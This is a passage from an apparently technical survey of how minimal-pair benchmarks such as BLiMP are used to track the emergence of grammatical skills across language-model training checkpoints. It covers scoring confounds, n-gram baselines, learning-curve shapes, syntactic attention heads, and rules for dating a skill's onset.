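Switching scoring rules partway through training can make a skill seem to emerge when it hasn't, so every checkpoint should be scored with the same rule. Even then, differences in token count can move accuracy at step 0 away from 50%. An untrained model's log probability for a sentence falls by about 10.8 nats with each extra token. Under the whole-sentence rule, the model therefore passes nearly every pair in which the acceptable sentence has fewer tokens and fails nearly every pair in which it has more. If 30% of pairs are of the first kind, 10% are of the second and the other 60% have equal token counts, accuracy at step 0 is about 60%.

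An extra token lowers a sentence's total log-probability. This penalty shrinks as the model improves, so accuracy can drift even if the model's knowledge of grammar stays the same. The simplest remedy is to keep only the pairs whose sentences have the same number of tokens in the model's own tokenizer. Whole-sentence and per-token scoring always agree on those pairs.

A pass rate doesn't show improvement on pairs the model still fails, so it is also worth saving each pair's margin, which is the acceptable sentence's score minus the unacceptable one's. The median margin is a better summary than the mean, which a few extreme pairs can dominate.

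A large margin doesn't necessarily indicate knowledge, though. Of the four models that Warstadt and colleagues tested, only GPT-2 was fairly consistently more accurate on pairs with larger log-probability margins. Early checkpoints may resemble the weaker models in this respect, so the margin should only supplement the pass rate.

### What a pair controls

The formal case for minimal pairs comes from Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*. They assume that a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, *P*(*m*), and on whether the wording contains an error. If errors have a small probability *ε*, and *K* different errors are possible, their assumptions give roughly:

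- *P*(acceptable) = *P*(*m*) × (1 − *ε*)
- *P*(unacceptable) = *P*(*m*) × *ε* × (1 − *ε*)/*K*

Dividing the first by the second cancels the message and leaves *K*/*ε*, so the margin is ln(*K*/*ε*) regardless of what the sentence is about. With an error rate of 1% and ten possible errors, the margin is 6.9 nats.

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences controls for the message only if both sentences suggest the same one. GPT-2 gives *The moon emerge* a higher probability than *The moons emerge*, although only the second is grammatical. The ungrammatical string is one edit away from *The moon emerges*, which is a more likely message because Earth has one moon. Plausibility outweighs grammar in this pair, so the model's failure is weak evidence about its knowledge of agreement.

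Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. As they predicted, the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and probability separated unpaired acceptable and unacceptable sentences poorly. Raw probability also reflects a sentence's message, so it could not show whether a single sentence is acceptable even in a model with perfect grammar. It therefore can't be used to test the view of some critics, who argue that a model with real grammatical knowledge should be able to judge a sentence on its own, as people can. Asking the model directly is no better for tracking, because a checkpoint may have learned the grammar long before it can answer questions about it.

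The sentences in a pair can still differ in several other ways. The acceptable *Rose wasn't disturbing Mark* and the unacceptable *Rose wasn't boasting Mark* contain different verbs, so the score partly reflects how common each verb is. It also depends on whether the model has learned that *boast* can't take an object like *Mark*, which is closer to vocabulary than to a general rule of syntax.

When an adjective separates the determiner from the noun, as in *that nice man*, the accuracy of BLiMP's 5-gram model falls by 35 points on average, while the neural models lose only 3 to 5. A model can therefore get pairs without the adjective right by memorising two-word phrases.

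Plausibility is more disputed. The templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as *Sam ran around some glaciers*. Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does no harm because both sentences in the pair are equally odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) replies that oddness might interact with the grammatical contrast, and cites evidence that oddness affects people's choices between paired sentences.

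### Simple baselines on BLiMP

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also asked how much of BLiMP a system could solve without any grammar. They compared BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on speech to children, with two 5-gram models trained on the same text, one using words and the other using only parts of speech. They also wrote simple rules by hand, such as choosing the shorter sentence or the one without the word *ever*.

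| System | Average accuracy on BLiMP |
|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 60.7% |
| 5-gram model of words | 50.7% |
| 5-gram model of parts of speech | 37.9% |
| Pairs that at least one 5-gram model passes | 68.3% |
| Hand-written rules | 84.4% |

In 23 of the 67 paradigms, at least one 5-gram model beat BabyBERTa. The hand-written rules got every pair right in at least 14 paradigms. The rule about *ever* is enough to get every pair right in the paradigm that includes the truck sentence, so a model that just assigns *ever* a low probability would pass it without learning when the word is allowed.

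The high combined score in the fourth row is weaker evidence than it looks. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues take it as a sign that many paradigms test surface patterns, but if two systems with accuracies of 50.7% and 37.9% made unrelated errors, at least one would still be right on about 69% of pairs.

The hand-written rules show that most paradigms contain a surface cue, but they don't show that models use it. People wrote the rules separately for each paradigm, knowing the correct answers, whereas a language model is never given the labels. The larger 5-gram model that Warstadt and colleagues trained on 3.1 billion tokens of news also scored well below GPT-2 in every group. The critique is strongest for small models and early checkpoints, whose scores are close enough to the baselines that a shortcut could explain them.

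### Paradigms that cancel a shortcut

The best argument for BLiMP is that many of its paradigms come in opposing versions. In *Brett knew what many waiters find*, the clause lacks an object, so *what* is right and *that* is wrong. The reverse is true when the clause has an object, as in *Brett knew that many waiters find keys*. A model that prefers *that* regardless of the syntax will do badly on the first version and well on the second.

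BabyBERTa scored 91% and 92% on the two paradigms where *that* is correct, but 29% and 15% on the two where a *wh*-word is. It averaged 57% over the four, compared with 50% for the word 5-gram model. Someone who tracked only the first two would have recorded a skill that the model almost certainly lacked. Warstadt and colleagues use the same four paradigms to warn of this problem, and conclude that claims about a grammatical concept need several paradigms.

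### Pairs for parasitic gaps

Some sets build the opposing versions into each item. This is especially useful for parasitic gaps, which are missing objects that a sentence allows only because it has another missing object. *Which article did you file without reading?* is acceptable, but *Which article did you file the report without reading?* is not. Bazin and colleagues describe a set by Lan, Chemla and Katzir that has 8,064 items of this kind, generated from a small grammar. It also has 6,624 items for a related construction.

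Each item has four versions, as in this simplified example:

| Opening | Gap after *annoy* | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| *who* | She knows who John's talking to will annoy soon. | She knows who John's talking to will annoy you soon. |
| *that* | She knows that John's talking to Mary will annoy soon. | She knows that John's talking to Mary will annoy you soon. |

The gap is right after *who* and wrong after *that*. Two scores follow:

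- gap preference = log *P*(*soon*) − log *P*(*you*), both measured right after *annoy*
- difference in differences = gap preference after *who* − gap preference after *that*

The second score removes any general preference for one of the two words, which matters because *you* is far more likely than *soon* after *annoy*. GPT-2 had a positive gap preference after *who* in only 5.6% of items, but a positive difference in differences in 68.8%. The second score is a less strict test, since a model can pass it while still preferring the wrong sentence in one of the two contexts.

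*Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock, 2025) argues that faulty items caused some of GPT-2's failures. For example, *John's talking* can mean *John is talking*, which changes the structure of the sentence. Removing the items with this ambiguity raised the two figures only to 7.0% and 72.9%, but on a new set they rose to 60% and 80%.

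The new set had only ten items, so 60% means six successes. It also used simpler subjects and different words, so ambiguity may not have been the main problem. The experiment is still a good reason to check items before concluding that a model lacks a skill.

### Newer sets and what they add

*ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is a Chinese set with 118 paradigms of 300 pairs each, in 15 groups. Earlier Chinese sets had at most 38 paradigms. Eight linguists wrote the templates, drawing on a syntax textbook, journal articles and BLiMP. Native speakers agreed with 94.6% of the labels. The set covers constructions that English lacks, such as the classifiers that Chinese puts between a number and a noun. Some of the ungrammatical sentences are missing a word, so the sentences in a pair often differ in length, and Liu and colleagues use the per-token score. This avoids automatically favouring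 the shorter sentence, but it could still favour the longer one.

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoSH-BENCH, which tests rules that children learn from very few examples. It has nine paradigms of 500 pairs, covering yes/no questions, islands, binding and the contraction *wanna*. All the words are among the 3,000 most frequent in both Wikipedia and a corpus of child-appropriate text, so a model trained on either should have seen them often. This helps early in training, when a checkpoint might fail a pair only because it hasn't learned a word like *casserole*. The researchers checked the pairs by hand in two rounds, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every paradigm, which suggests that few pairs are faulty.

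The binding pairs are hard to solve with simple statistics, since 5-gram models trained on 10 to 100 million words scored only 43% to 49% on them. The *wanna* pairs are less reliable. They contrast sentences such as *When do you wanna laugh?* and *Who do you wanna laugh?* A 5-gram model trained on 50 million words passed 74.6% of them, but when Yang and colleagues trained it on a version of the same corpus that included a few more sentences showing the question and binding rules, it passed only 5.8%. All 500 pairs depend on one word, so a small change in the training text can change the results on most of them at once.

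BLiMP's seven polarity paradigms have a similar weakness, since they all use *ever*. Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) offer more variety in *BLiMPPI*, which has 12,866 polarity pairs in 33 languages, made by altering natural sentences. Multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the pairs that a 5-gram model passed and 87.7% on the rest. Whether the 5-gram model passed a pair predicted errors better than any other property the researchers examined, and they recommend that every such benchmark report a 5-gram baseline.

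Natural sentences bring more variety but also more faulty pairs. In an audit of 17 languages, reviewers flagged 9.6% of judgments overall and 30% in English, and Güven and colleagues then corrected or removed the flagged pairs. These rates probably overstate how common faulty pairs were before correction, because two thirds of a typical sample were the pairs on which models most strongly preferred one sentence. Reviewing such pairs is still an efficient way to find mistakes in any set.

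Other sets are much smaller. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian set, has about ten hand-written pairs per construction. A set that size can cover constructions that are hard to generate automatically, but accuracy on each construction moves in steps of about ten points, which is too coarse to track a single construction across checkpoints.

### Choosing paradigms for tracking

A paradigm is useful for tracking if its floor is known and a simple baseline fails on it. The most informative baseline is a 5-gram model trained on the same text as the language model, or on a large sample of it. The scores from Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, whose model saw only speech to children, illustrate how to read the results:

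| Paradigm | Word 5-gram | Use for tracking |
|---|---|---|
| *Ever* with and without a negation | 100% | none, because word sequences are enough |
| Irregular participles used as verbs | 99.4% | none, for the same reason |
| *That* or a *wh*-word, four paradigms | 50.2% on average | good, but only as a set |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 28.3% | good, with a floor below 50% |

In the last row's example, *The sisters who met Cheryl bake*, the nearest noun is singular, so local word sequences favour *bakes*. If accuracy rises from 28% to 50%, the model may only have stopped following the nearest noun. Accuracy above 50% is the first evidence that it has learned agreement. If the baseline scores above 50% on a paradigm, or unequal token counts raise accuracy at step 0, the threshold should be the higher of the baseline score and the step 0 accuracy.

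The items also need to vary. A thousand pairs from one template use different words in nearly the same structure, so they reduce random noise without testing whether the skill extends to other sentences. It helps to use several templates for each rule and to report accuracy separately for each template and key word. If accuracy rises between checkpoints because of a handful of verbs, the model has probably learned those verbs first. For agreement, Warstadt and colleagues suggest testing made-up words, which a model cannot have memorised in either form.

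## Reading minimal-pair accuracy over training

Minimal-pair accuracy is hardest to interpret early in training, when a model may prefer the acceptable sentence only because it has learned which words are common or which tend to follow each other.

### Word frequencies first, structure later

In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) compared checkpoints of a small GPT-2-style model with much simpler models. They correlated each checkpoint's accuracy with each simple model's accuracy across all 67 BLiMP paradigms. A high correlation means that the two models do well on the same paradigms and badly on the same ones, whatever their average accuracy.

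The simplest comparison was a unigram model, which scores sentences only by how common their words are. It got every pair right in seven paradigms, 98.1% right in another, and every pair wrong in eight more. The GPT-2-style model resembled the unigram model at first. It did well from the start on six of the eight paradigms that word frequency solves. It also did well on four of the eight where frequency always favours the wrong sentence, but in three of the other four it started at 0% and climbed later. A climb from 0% to 50% in such a paradigm shows only that the model has stopped following word frequency.

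Choshen and colleagues also trained two versions of their model that ignore word order, one averaging over all the preceding words and the other over only the last five. Early in training, the normal model correlated better with both of these versions than with n-gram models. Later it correlated better with the n-gram models, which do use word order, and especially with the bigram model, which looks at one preceding word. Eventually its correlation with the n-gram models fell too.

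The researchers conclude that models first resemble a bag of words, then word-sequence models, and only later become sensitive to structure. The first stage is less certain because the early match might have little to do with word order. The altered versions are neural networks with nearly the same design and training as the normal model, while n-gram models are tables of counts. The evidence for the last stage is indirect: the depth of a sentence's parse tree predicted accuracy worse than sentence length at first and better later, but neither predicted it well.

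### A similar order in different models

Four runs that differed only in their random seed had very similar accuracy lists by step 10,000. To compare models of different sizes, Choshen and colleagues matched checkpoints by average loss instead of by step. The lists for a 4-layer and a 12-layer model then correlated above 0.9. The two models also tended to pass the same individual pairs, with an agreement of 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The training text mattered more than the seed, though its effect shrank as training went on.

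This suggests that researchers can use a small model to predict which paradigms a larger one will master early. But part of the similarity may come from BLiMP itself. If all models assign higher probability to common words, they will all pass the paradigms where the common word is right and fail those where it is wrong. The correlations also compare levels of accuracy, not when skills appear. To show that one skill reliably appears before another, a researcher would have to measure when each appears in every run.

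### Fast gains, slow gains and no gains

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues show in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) that the 67 paradigms behave differently early in training. They trained small Llama-style models for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. In 19 paradigms, accuracy already averaged at least 70% over steps 100 to 300. In 27 others, it never reached 80%. In the remaining 21, it rose clearly during the run.

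The training loss fell from 7.6 to 6.1 nats over those first checkpoints, so the model still predicted text very poorly. It probably succeeded on the 19 early paradigms by relying on word frequencies and common phrases. Some of the 21 paradigms that rose later began far below chance. One island paradigm averaged 29.0% over the same early steps and peaked at 81.2%, so a good part of its rise came from the model losing an early preference for the ungrammatical sentences.

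*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) reports steep early gains on agreement and slow ones on islands and filler-gap contrasts, in which a question word such as *what* must match a gap later in the sentence. Each point on its learning curves is a separate model, trained to completion on a different amount of text. A model that has finished training on 10 million words has usually been trained on them many times, whereas a checkpoint taken 10 million words into a run has been trained on them once. The curves therefore show how much text a skill needs, but not when it appears within a run.

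The training set-up also affects when accuracy rises. In the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues trained, accuracy on most groups of paradigms barely moved during the first 100 million tokens, then rose steeply and levelled off at around a billion. Their batches held only 16,384 tokens, so 100 million tokens took about 6,100 updates, whereas Pythia processes that many tokens in fewer than 50.

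Individual curves can be much less orderly than these averages. In *Fifty Shapes of BLiMP* (2024), Bunzeck and Zarrieß tracked small Llama-style models and Pythia. Accuracy on many paradigms rose quickly and then flattened, but on others it rose late, dipped, or fluctuated erratically. In *Subword Models Struggle with Word Learning, but Surprisal Hides It* (2025), the same researchers found that models that read single characters learned to recognise words before they learned syntax, while models that read word pieces, as most do, learned both at the same time. A gain on minimal pairs may therefore come partly from words the model has only just learned.

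### Curves that fall before they rise

Liu and colleagues evaluated 705 checkpoints: 47 from each of 15 runs, covering five model sizes and three seeds. In at least four groups of paradigms, accuracy dipped slightly at around 100 million tokens and then rose again. They examined one paradigm more closely to find out why accuracy might fall. In English, its pairs look roughly like this:

- acceptable: *That man will do what?*
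- unacceptable: *Any man will do what?*

They split each sentence after *man* and compared the probabilities the model gave each part in the two versions. Over the first million tokens, the model came to give *any man* a higher probability than *that man*, but it gave the rest of the sentence about the same probability after either phrase, so accuracy fell. Between 10 and 100 million tokens, it came to give *that man* the higher probability. It also started to give the rest of the sentence a higher probability after *that man* than after *any man*, but only at around 100 million tokens.

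With whole-sentence scores, the margin is the sum of these two parts:

- opening = log *P*(*that man*) − log *P*(*any man*)
- remainder = log *P*(*will do what* | *that man*) − log *P*(*will do what* | *any man*)

The opening is a weak test of the rule, because Chinese sentences can begin with *any*, as in the benchmark's own equivalent of *Anyone can go*. This sentence is unacceptable because it combines *any* with the question, and only the remainder tests that combination. Both the early fall in accuracy and the start of the recovery came from the opening, so dating the skill from the recovery would put it too early. Saving the two parts separately avoids this error without extra work.

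Liu and colleagues speculate that models learn patterns within phrases first and dependencies across a sentence later. Their evidence comes from one paradigm in one 410-million-parameter model, so it explains how a dip can arise but doesn't show that other dips have the same cause.

### Paradigms that stay below chance or get worse

In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) plotted all 67 curves for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. Some paradigms stayed well below chance throughout. Accuracy ended at 23.2% on one that contrasts sentences such as *Every guest was there laughing* with the unacceptable *There was every guest laughing*. The acceptable sentence has an unusual word order, while the other opens with the very common *There was*. The model probably favors the common opening, a preference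 that more text reinforces.

Accuracy on another paradigm rose early and then declined, ending at 36.2%. Its pairs contrast sentences like *It's himself that Robert admires* with unacceptable ones like *It's himself that admires Robert*. Far more training doesn't reliably produce high accuracy on either paradigm. SmolLM2, a model of similar size trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored about 34% on both. Llama-3 70B scored 57.6% on the first and 49.6% on the second.

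Choshen and colleagues also found paradigms on which accuracy started high and then fell, in some cases almost to 0%. Simple rules solve some of these, such as always preferring *he* to *himself*, or *not ever* to *probably ever*. They attribute the pattern to early checkpoints resembling n-gram models, which can easily learn such rules, and later checkpoints becoming less like n-gram models. If so, the high early accuracy didn't reflect grammatical knowledge, and the fall doesn't mean that the model lost any.

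The fall isn't inevitable either. Every model that Renduchintala and Bhatia trained for their data experiments finished with at least 98.5% accuracy on the two paradigms these rules solve. Their models had three times as many layers and different training text, and either of these might explain the higher accuracy.

### Adding a missing construction to the training text

Low accuracy might mean that a model cannot learn a construction, or that the construction is rare in its training text. Renduchintala and Bhatia tested this on the nine paradigms where their baseline model scored below 50%. For each one, they trained a new model on 100 million tokens, repeated 20 times, and replaced 1% of the text with documents that another language model had written to include the construction. That added only about 3,000 relevant sentences. A control model's training text was also 1% synthetic, but those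 documents were not written to include any particular construction.

Accuracy rose in eight of the nine paradigms. Because the researchers scored every model on all of BLiMP, it is also possible to see how much each paradigm moved when the added text targeted one of the other eight:

| Paradigm | Baseline | Control | Text for other paradigms | Text for this paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *It's himself that Robert admires* | 37.2% | 44.7% | 28.1–50.8% | 78.9% |
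| *Every guest was there laughing* | 23.4% | 12.6% | 6.5–21.8% | 51.8% |
| *Ever* within the scope of *only* | 20.9% | 17.0% | 26.1–45.4% | 69.4% |
| Islands in subject clauses | 40.4% | 31.3% | 36.1–49.5% | 52.2% |
| Reflexives with a distractor noun | 49.0% | 50.4% | 44.9–51.9% | 46.0% |

In the first two rows, the targeted text clearly caused the gains. In the third, all eight of the other additions also raised accuracy, some by more than 20 points. In the fourth, text for a different paradigm raised accuracy almost as much as the targeted text. Renduchintala and Bhatia attribute the gains directly to the added constructions, but their control understates how much these scores vary. They report only one score per condition, so readers can't tell how much of the variation is random.

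The most extreme case was an untargeted paradigm that tests whether *only* permits *ever*. Accuracy on it was 55.1% in the baseline and between 74.0% and 98.4% in the nine targeted models. Adding questions such as *You saw which book?* raised it to 97.1%. A score that changes this much in response to unrelated text cannot be used to determine when a model learned a skill.

Even a large accuracy gain on a targeted paradigm may not mean that the model has learned a general rule. For the *himself* paradigm, replacing 0.01% of the text, which added about 30 relevant sentences, raised accuracy from 37.2% to 72.3%. Renduchintala and Bhatia take this as a sign that the model needs very little evidence to learn the construction. But the added sentences followed the same template as the test sentences, so the model could have learned that a noun rather than a verb comes next after *It's himself that*,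 without learning anything about what reflexives refer to. Testing reflexives in sentence patterns that the added text didn't contain would help to show whether the model learned more than the template.

### Separating generalisation from memory

A model could pass *Raymond is selling this sketch* because it has read the phrase *this sketch*. Muckatira and colleagues tried to separate this kind of memory from generalisation. They were looking for a natural counterpart to grokking, in which a model fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. Their procedure was as follows:

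1. For each minimal pair, take the shortest phrase that contains both the word that differs and the word that determines its correct form, such as *this sketch* and *this sketches*.
2. Search the training text for both versions.
3. Call the pair exposed if either version appears word for word, and unexposed otherwise.
4. Find the first checkpoint at which each group reaches 80% accuracy. The lag is the number of steps between them.

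The method suits only some paradigms. The researchers left out those that the model learned too early or too late, those where the relevant phrase is the whole sentence, and those with fewer than 100 exposed pairs. Six remained. These are the lags for three runs of a 60-million-parameter model, where 100 steps cover about 10 million tokens:

| Paradigm | Exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Lag in each run (steps) |
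|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement, noun differs | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Determiner–noun agreement, determiner differs | 883 | 117 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Subject–verb agreement, verb differs | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject–verb agreement, subject differs | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past participles | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
| *There is soon to be* and *There is willing to be* | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

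To check whether group size alone could explain the lags, Muckatira and colleagues randomly divided each paradigm 1,000 times into groups of the same sizes. In five of the six paradigms, the observed lag was significantly larger than the lags from the random divisions in at least two runs. They dropped the sixth and describe delayed generalisation in five phenomena, but they selected those five partly for having a lag, so it is fairer to report the result as five out of six.

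The lags are real, but memory of phrases may not be their main cause. Phrases that occur in the training text tend to contain common words, so exposed pairs may be easier from the start, and random splits don't control for that. The first paradigm in the table supports this explanation. Over steps 100 to 300, accuracy averaged 57% across all its pairs. A second set of listed accuracies, which appears to cover only the unexposed pairs, averaged about 22% over the same steps. If so, the exposed pairs averaged roughly 62%. A 40-point gap so early in training is more likely to come from word frequency than from remembered phrases. Matching the two groups on word frequency would be a better test.

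The way the method counts exposure probably makes the lags smaller. A pair counts as exposed if its phrase appears anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the group has reached 80%. It also counts if only the unacceptable version appears, which would favour the wrong answer. For example, *student perform* appears in *help the student perform*.

Models with 35 and 130 million parameters generally had lags too. The smaller model reached 80% accuracy on unexposed pairs earlier in most paradigms. The researchers suggested that its limited capacity forced it to generalise sooner, but its learning rate was also twice as high, which could explain the difference.

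The split is still useful for tracking a skill. If accuracy has improved only on the exposed pairs, the model may just have learned those words and phrases well. Improvement on unexposed pairs is better evidence that the model has learned a rule, although its training data may have contained the same construction with other words.

### Attention that follows grammar

Muckatira and colleagues also found that as accuracy on unexposed pairs rose, a few attention heads began to attend much more from the word that differs to the word that determines its form. In one head, this attention weight rose by about 0.8 for *this sketch*. For other paradigms, the largest increases were in other heads. The shared timing is weak evidence that one change caused the other, because much else changes over the same training steps.

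Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, went further by intervening during training. They studied BERT, a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. They wanted to know whether it needs syntactic attention structure, meaning heads whose attention follows the grammatical links between words, such as the link from a verb to its object. They measured this structure in three steps:

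1. For every word, record which other word each head links it to most strongly, counting attention in either direction.
2. For each type of grammatical link, choose the head that most often picks the right word.
3. Compute the share of words for which the chosen heads pick the right one, known as the unlabelled attachment score.

In all three of their runs, this score jumped within a short interval and then levelled off. Average BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply soon afterwards. Both changes happened during a drop in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. They were still abrupt when the researchers replaced the two accuracy scores with continuous ones, so the abruptness is not just a result of counting passes and failures. The timing also varied less between paradigms than in the studies of smaller models. Accuracy on most paradigms improved clearly when the average did, although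 it fell on a few when the attention structure formed.

Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

| Syntactic attention structure | Loss on masked tokens | BLiMP average |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
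| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure lowered BLiMP accuracy by seven points. General damage to the model doesn't easily explain this drop, because encouraging the structure raised the loss more but left BLiMP accuracy unchanged. When the researchers made the structure form at other points in training, accuracy still rose after it formed. These results are good evidence that the structure, or something closely tied to it, helps the model learn grammar.

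The suppressed model still scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the effect is smaller than the researchers suggest when they write that suppression prevents complex grammatical abilities from emerging. Some of that 67% may come from word sequences, since Warstadt and colleagues' 5-gram model got 61.2%, though that was a different kind of model trained on different text.

The penalty may also have caused some of the accuracy loss by weakening the model's use of local context. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and the suppressed model attended less to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention might also affect a related factor.

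Across 25 finished public BERT runs with different seeds, the amount of structure, measured by attachment score, also didn't correlate with BLiMP accuracy. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other results. When the researchers encouraged the structure, BLiMP accuracy began to rise before the attachment score levelled off, so a model may need only a certain amount of structure, and all 25 runs could have had that much.

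### Does the same hold for models that predict the next token?

Aoyama and Wilcox found the same order of events in models that predict the next token, with the attachment score rising abruptly before BLiMP accuracy improved. When they trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a penalty like the one Chen and colleagues used, both scores were lower.

In these models, induction heads form at about the same time as the attention structure, and Aoyama and Wilcox treat the two as parts of one transition. So we can't tell from the timing alone which one matters for syntax. The penalty is more informative because it targets grammatical links, but two-layer models are very different from the models most people want to track.

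They were mainly interested in how well a model's predictions match human reading times. This match was best around the transition and then usually declined as the model kept improving at predicting text. Suppressing the attention structure mostly improved the match at the end of training, even though it lowered BLiMP accuracy. A higher BLiMP score therefore doesn't mean that a model processes sentences more like a person.

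Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether a finished model still depends on such heads. They used GPT-2 small, in which earlier work had found four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. Their 48 test sentences each contain a subject and a distracting noun. For example, a model could continue *The flower by the bed is* with *blooming* if it treats the flower as the subject, or with *made* if it treats the bed as the subject.

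They scored the model's preference on a scale where 1 matches its behaviour when the subject is the only noun and 0 matches its behaviour when the distractor is the only noun. The unmodified model averaged 0.94. When they forced the four heads to attend only to the distractor at the verb, the average fell to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject.

Doing the same to four random heads had a larger effect in 12.3% of simulations, too often to conclude that the subject–verb heads are special. On a broader measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, random heads had a larger effect in 3.5% of simulations, which is below the usual 5% significance threshold. Timkey and Linzen call the evidence mixed.

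This is compatible with the BERT results, because a structure can help a model learn a skill that other parts of the model later take over. Timkey and Linzen suggest this explanation, and also that other parts may carry the same information. The original GPT-2 release has no public checkpoints from earlier in training, so they couldn't test how the heads' role changed, but others could run the same test on Pythia. The test would have to be adapted to show when a model learns agreement, because *is* fits both nouns in these sentences and the test measures only which noun the model treats as the subject.

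For now, a jump in the attachment score is a useful sign that BLiMP accuracy may be about to rise. The score cannot replace the minimal pairs, because neither study shows which grammatical rules depend on the structure it measures.

### Which paradigms can date a skill

Regular subject–verb agreement is among the best skills to track. In the paradigm where the verb differs, accuracy on unexposed pairs started close to 50% and reached about 90% within 2,000 steps. Final accuracy was between 89.9% and 92.4% across the 11 models in Renduchintala and Bhatia's data experiments, so unrelated changes to the training text hardly affected it. But the subject is often right next to the verb, as in *Paula references Robert*, so the paradigm mostly shows when a model learns agreement between neighbouring words.

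Agreement across a relative clause is a stricter test, because the nearest noun agrees with the wrong verb form. The same 11 models finished training with accuracies between 53.5% and 62.6% on this test. A small model may therefore never show a clear onset on the paradigm that best isolates the skill. Tracking both kinds of agreement shows when a model learns the simple case and whether the skill extends to the harder one.

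Filler-gap contrasts are worth tracking only as complete sets of opposing paradigms. The polarity paradigms built on *ever* are poor choices, as are paradigms that a model can solve by preferring *he* to *himself*. Paradigms that start far below chance can still be useful if onset is defined as the point where accuracy on unexposed pairs rises above 50%.

Averaging all 67 paradigms hides most of these differences. Suppose a model behaves like the unigram model of Choshen and colleagues on the 16 paradigms where word frequency determines its choice, and guesses on the other 51. Its average is 50%, the same as if it guessed on everything. If it then starts guessing on the eight paradigms where word frequency gives the wrong answer, its accuracy on those rises from 0% to 50% and its average rises by six points, although it has learned no grammar.

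The average also gives some skills more weight than others. Fourteen of the 67 paradigms test agreement between a determiner and a noun or between a subject and a verb, so a jump in the average may mostly reflect when the model learned agreement. A large gain on a single paradigm barely changes the average. Even a rise of 48.5 points, the largest in the data experiments, adds only 0.7 points. Gains and losses can also cancel out. SmolLM2's average of 80.0% is almost the same as the 80.1% of the GPT-2 model trained on 10 billion tokens, but SmolLM2 scores about 14 points lower on the paradigm that tests *ever* within the scope of *only* and about 10 points higher on the one with sentences like *Every guest was there laughing*.

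## Dating an onset and ordering several skills

Dating a skill's onset from a curve of scores requires a rule for what counts as the onset. Different rules can give dates far enough apart to reverse the order of two skills. Sampling error, the metric and the random seed can also shift the dates.

### Four rules applied to one curve

Researchers mostly use four rules:

- **first crossing:** the first checkpoint at which the score reaches a fixed threshold
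- **held crossing:** the first checkpoint that begins a run of several, often three, at or above the threshold
- **first knot:** the first bend in a set of joined straight lines fitted to the curve
- **steepest rise:** the interval between neighbouring checkpoints with the largest gain

Here is an invented accuracy curve for 1,000 minimal pairs:

| Step | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
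|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 51 | 49 | 56 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 80 | 88 | 89 |

With a threshold of 70% and a fit of three joined lines, the rules give these dates:

| Rule | Onset |
|---|---|
| First knot | about step 600 |
| First crossing | step 1,200 |
| Steepest rise | between steps 1,400 and 1,600 |
| Held crossing, three checkpoints | step 1,600 |

The dates differ by up to 1,000 steps. Some of this difference is expected, because a threshold marks a later point in the rise than a knot does. The rest comes from the small dip at step 1,400. If accuracy there had been 71% instead of 69%, the held crossing would have been at step 1,200 and the steepest rise in the interval before it. The knot would not have moved, because the fit uses all ten points.

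The choice of threshold affects the onset date as much as the choice of rule does. The first crossing is at step 1,000 with a 60% threshold and at step 1,800 with an 85% threshold.

The first knot comes closest to what most people mean by an onset, and it works well on curves with a flat floor and one sharp rise. Aoyama and colleagues used it on prefix-matching scores, which usually have that shape. On a curve that dips or drifts before it rises, the first bend may be unrelated to the skill. The knot's position also depends on how many lines the researcher fits. For irregular curves, a held crossing a few points above the floor is safer.

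A first crossing can be misleading if the score later falls back. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) compares four versions of a 254-million-parameter model, each trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. The ordinary version started from random weights, and the other three were first trained on symbolic data such as logical derivations. The paper reports that the version trained on logic reached an average of 80% on a set of simple tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens than the ordinary version. But the ordinary version finished at 77.3%, so it apparently reached 80% and then fell back. If the rule had required the score to stay above 80% until the end, the ordinary version would have no onset, and the 36-billion-token gap could not be calculated.

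A single onset date cannot show whether a model later loses the skill. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2024) measures forgetting and stability as well as learning speed for individual tokens.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

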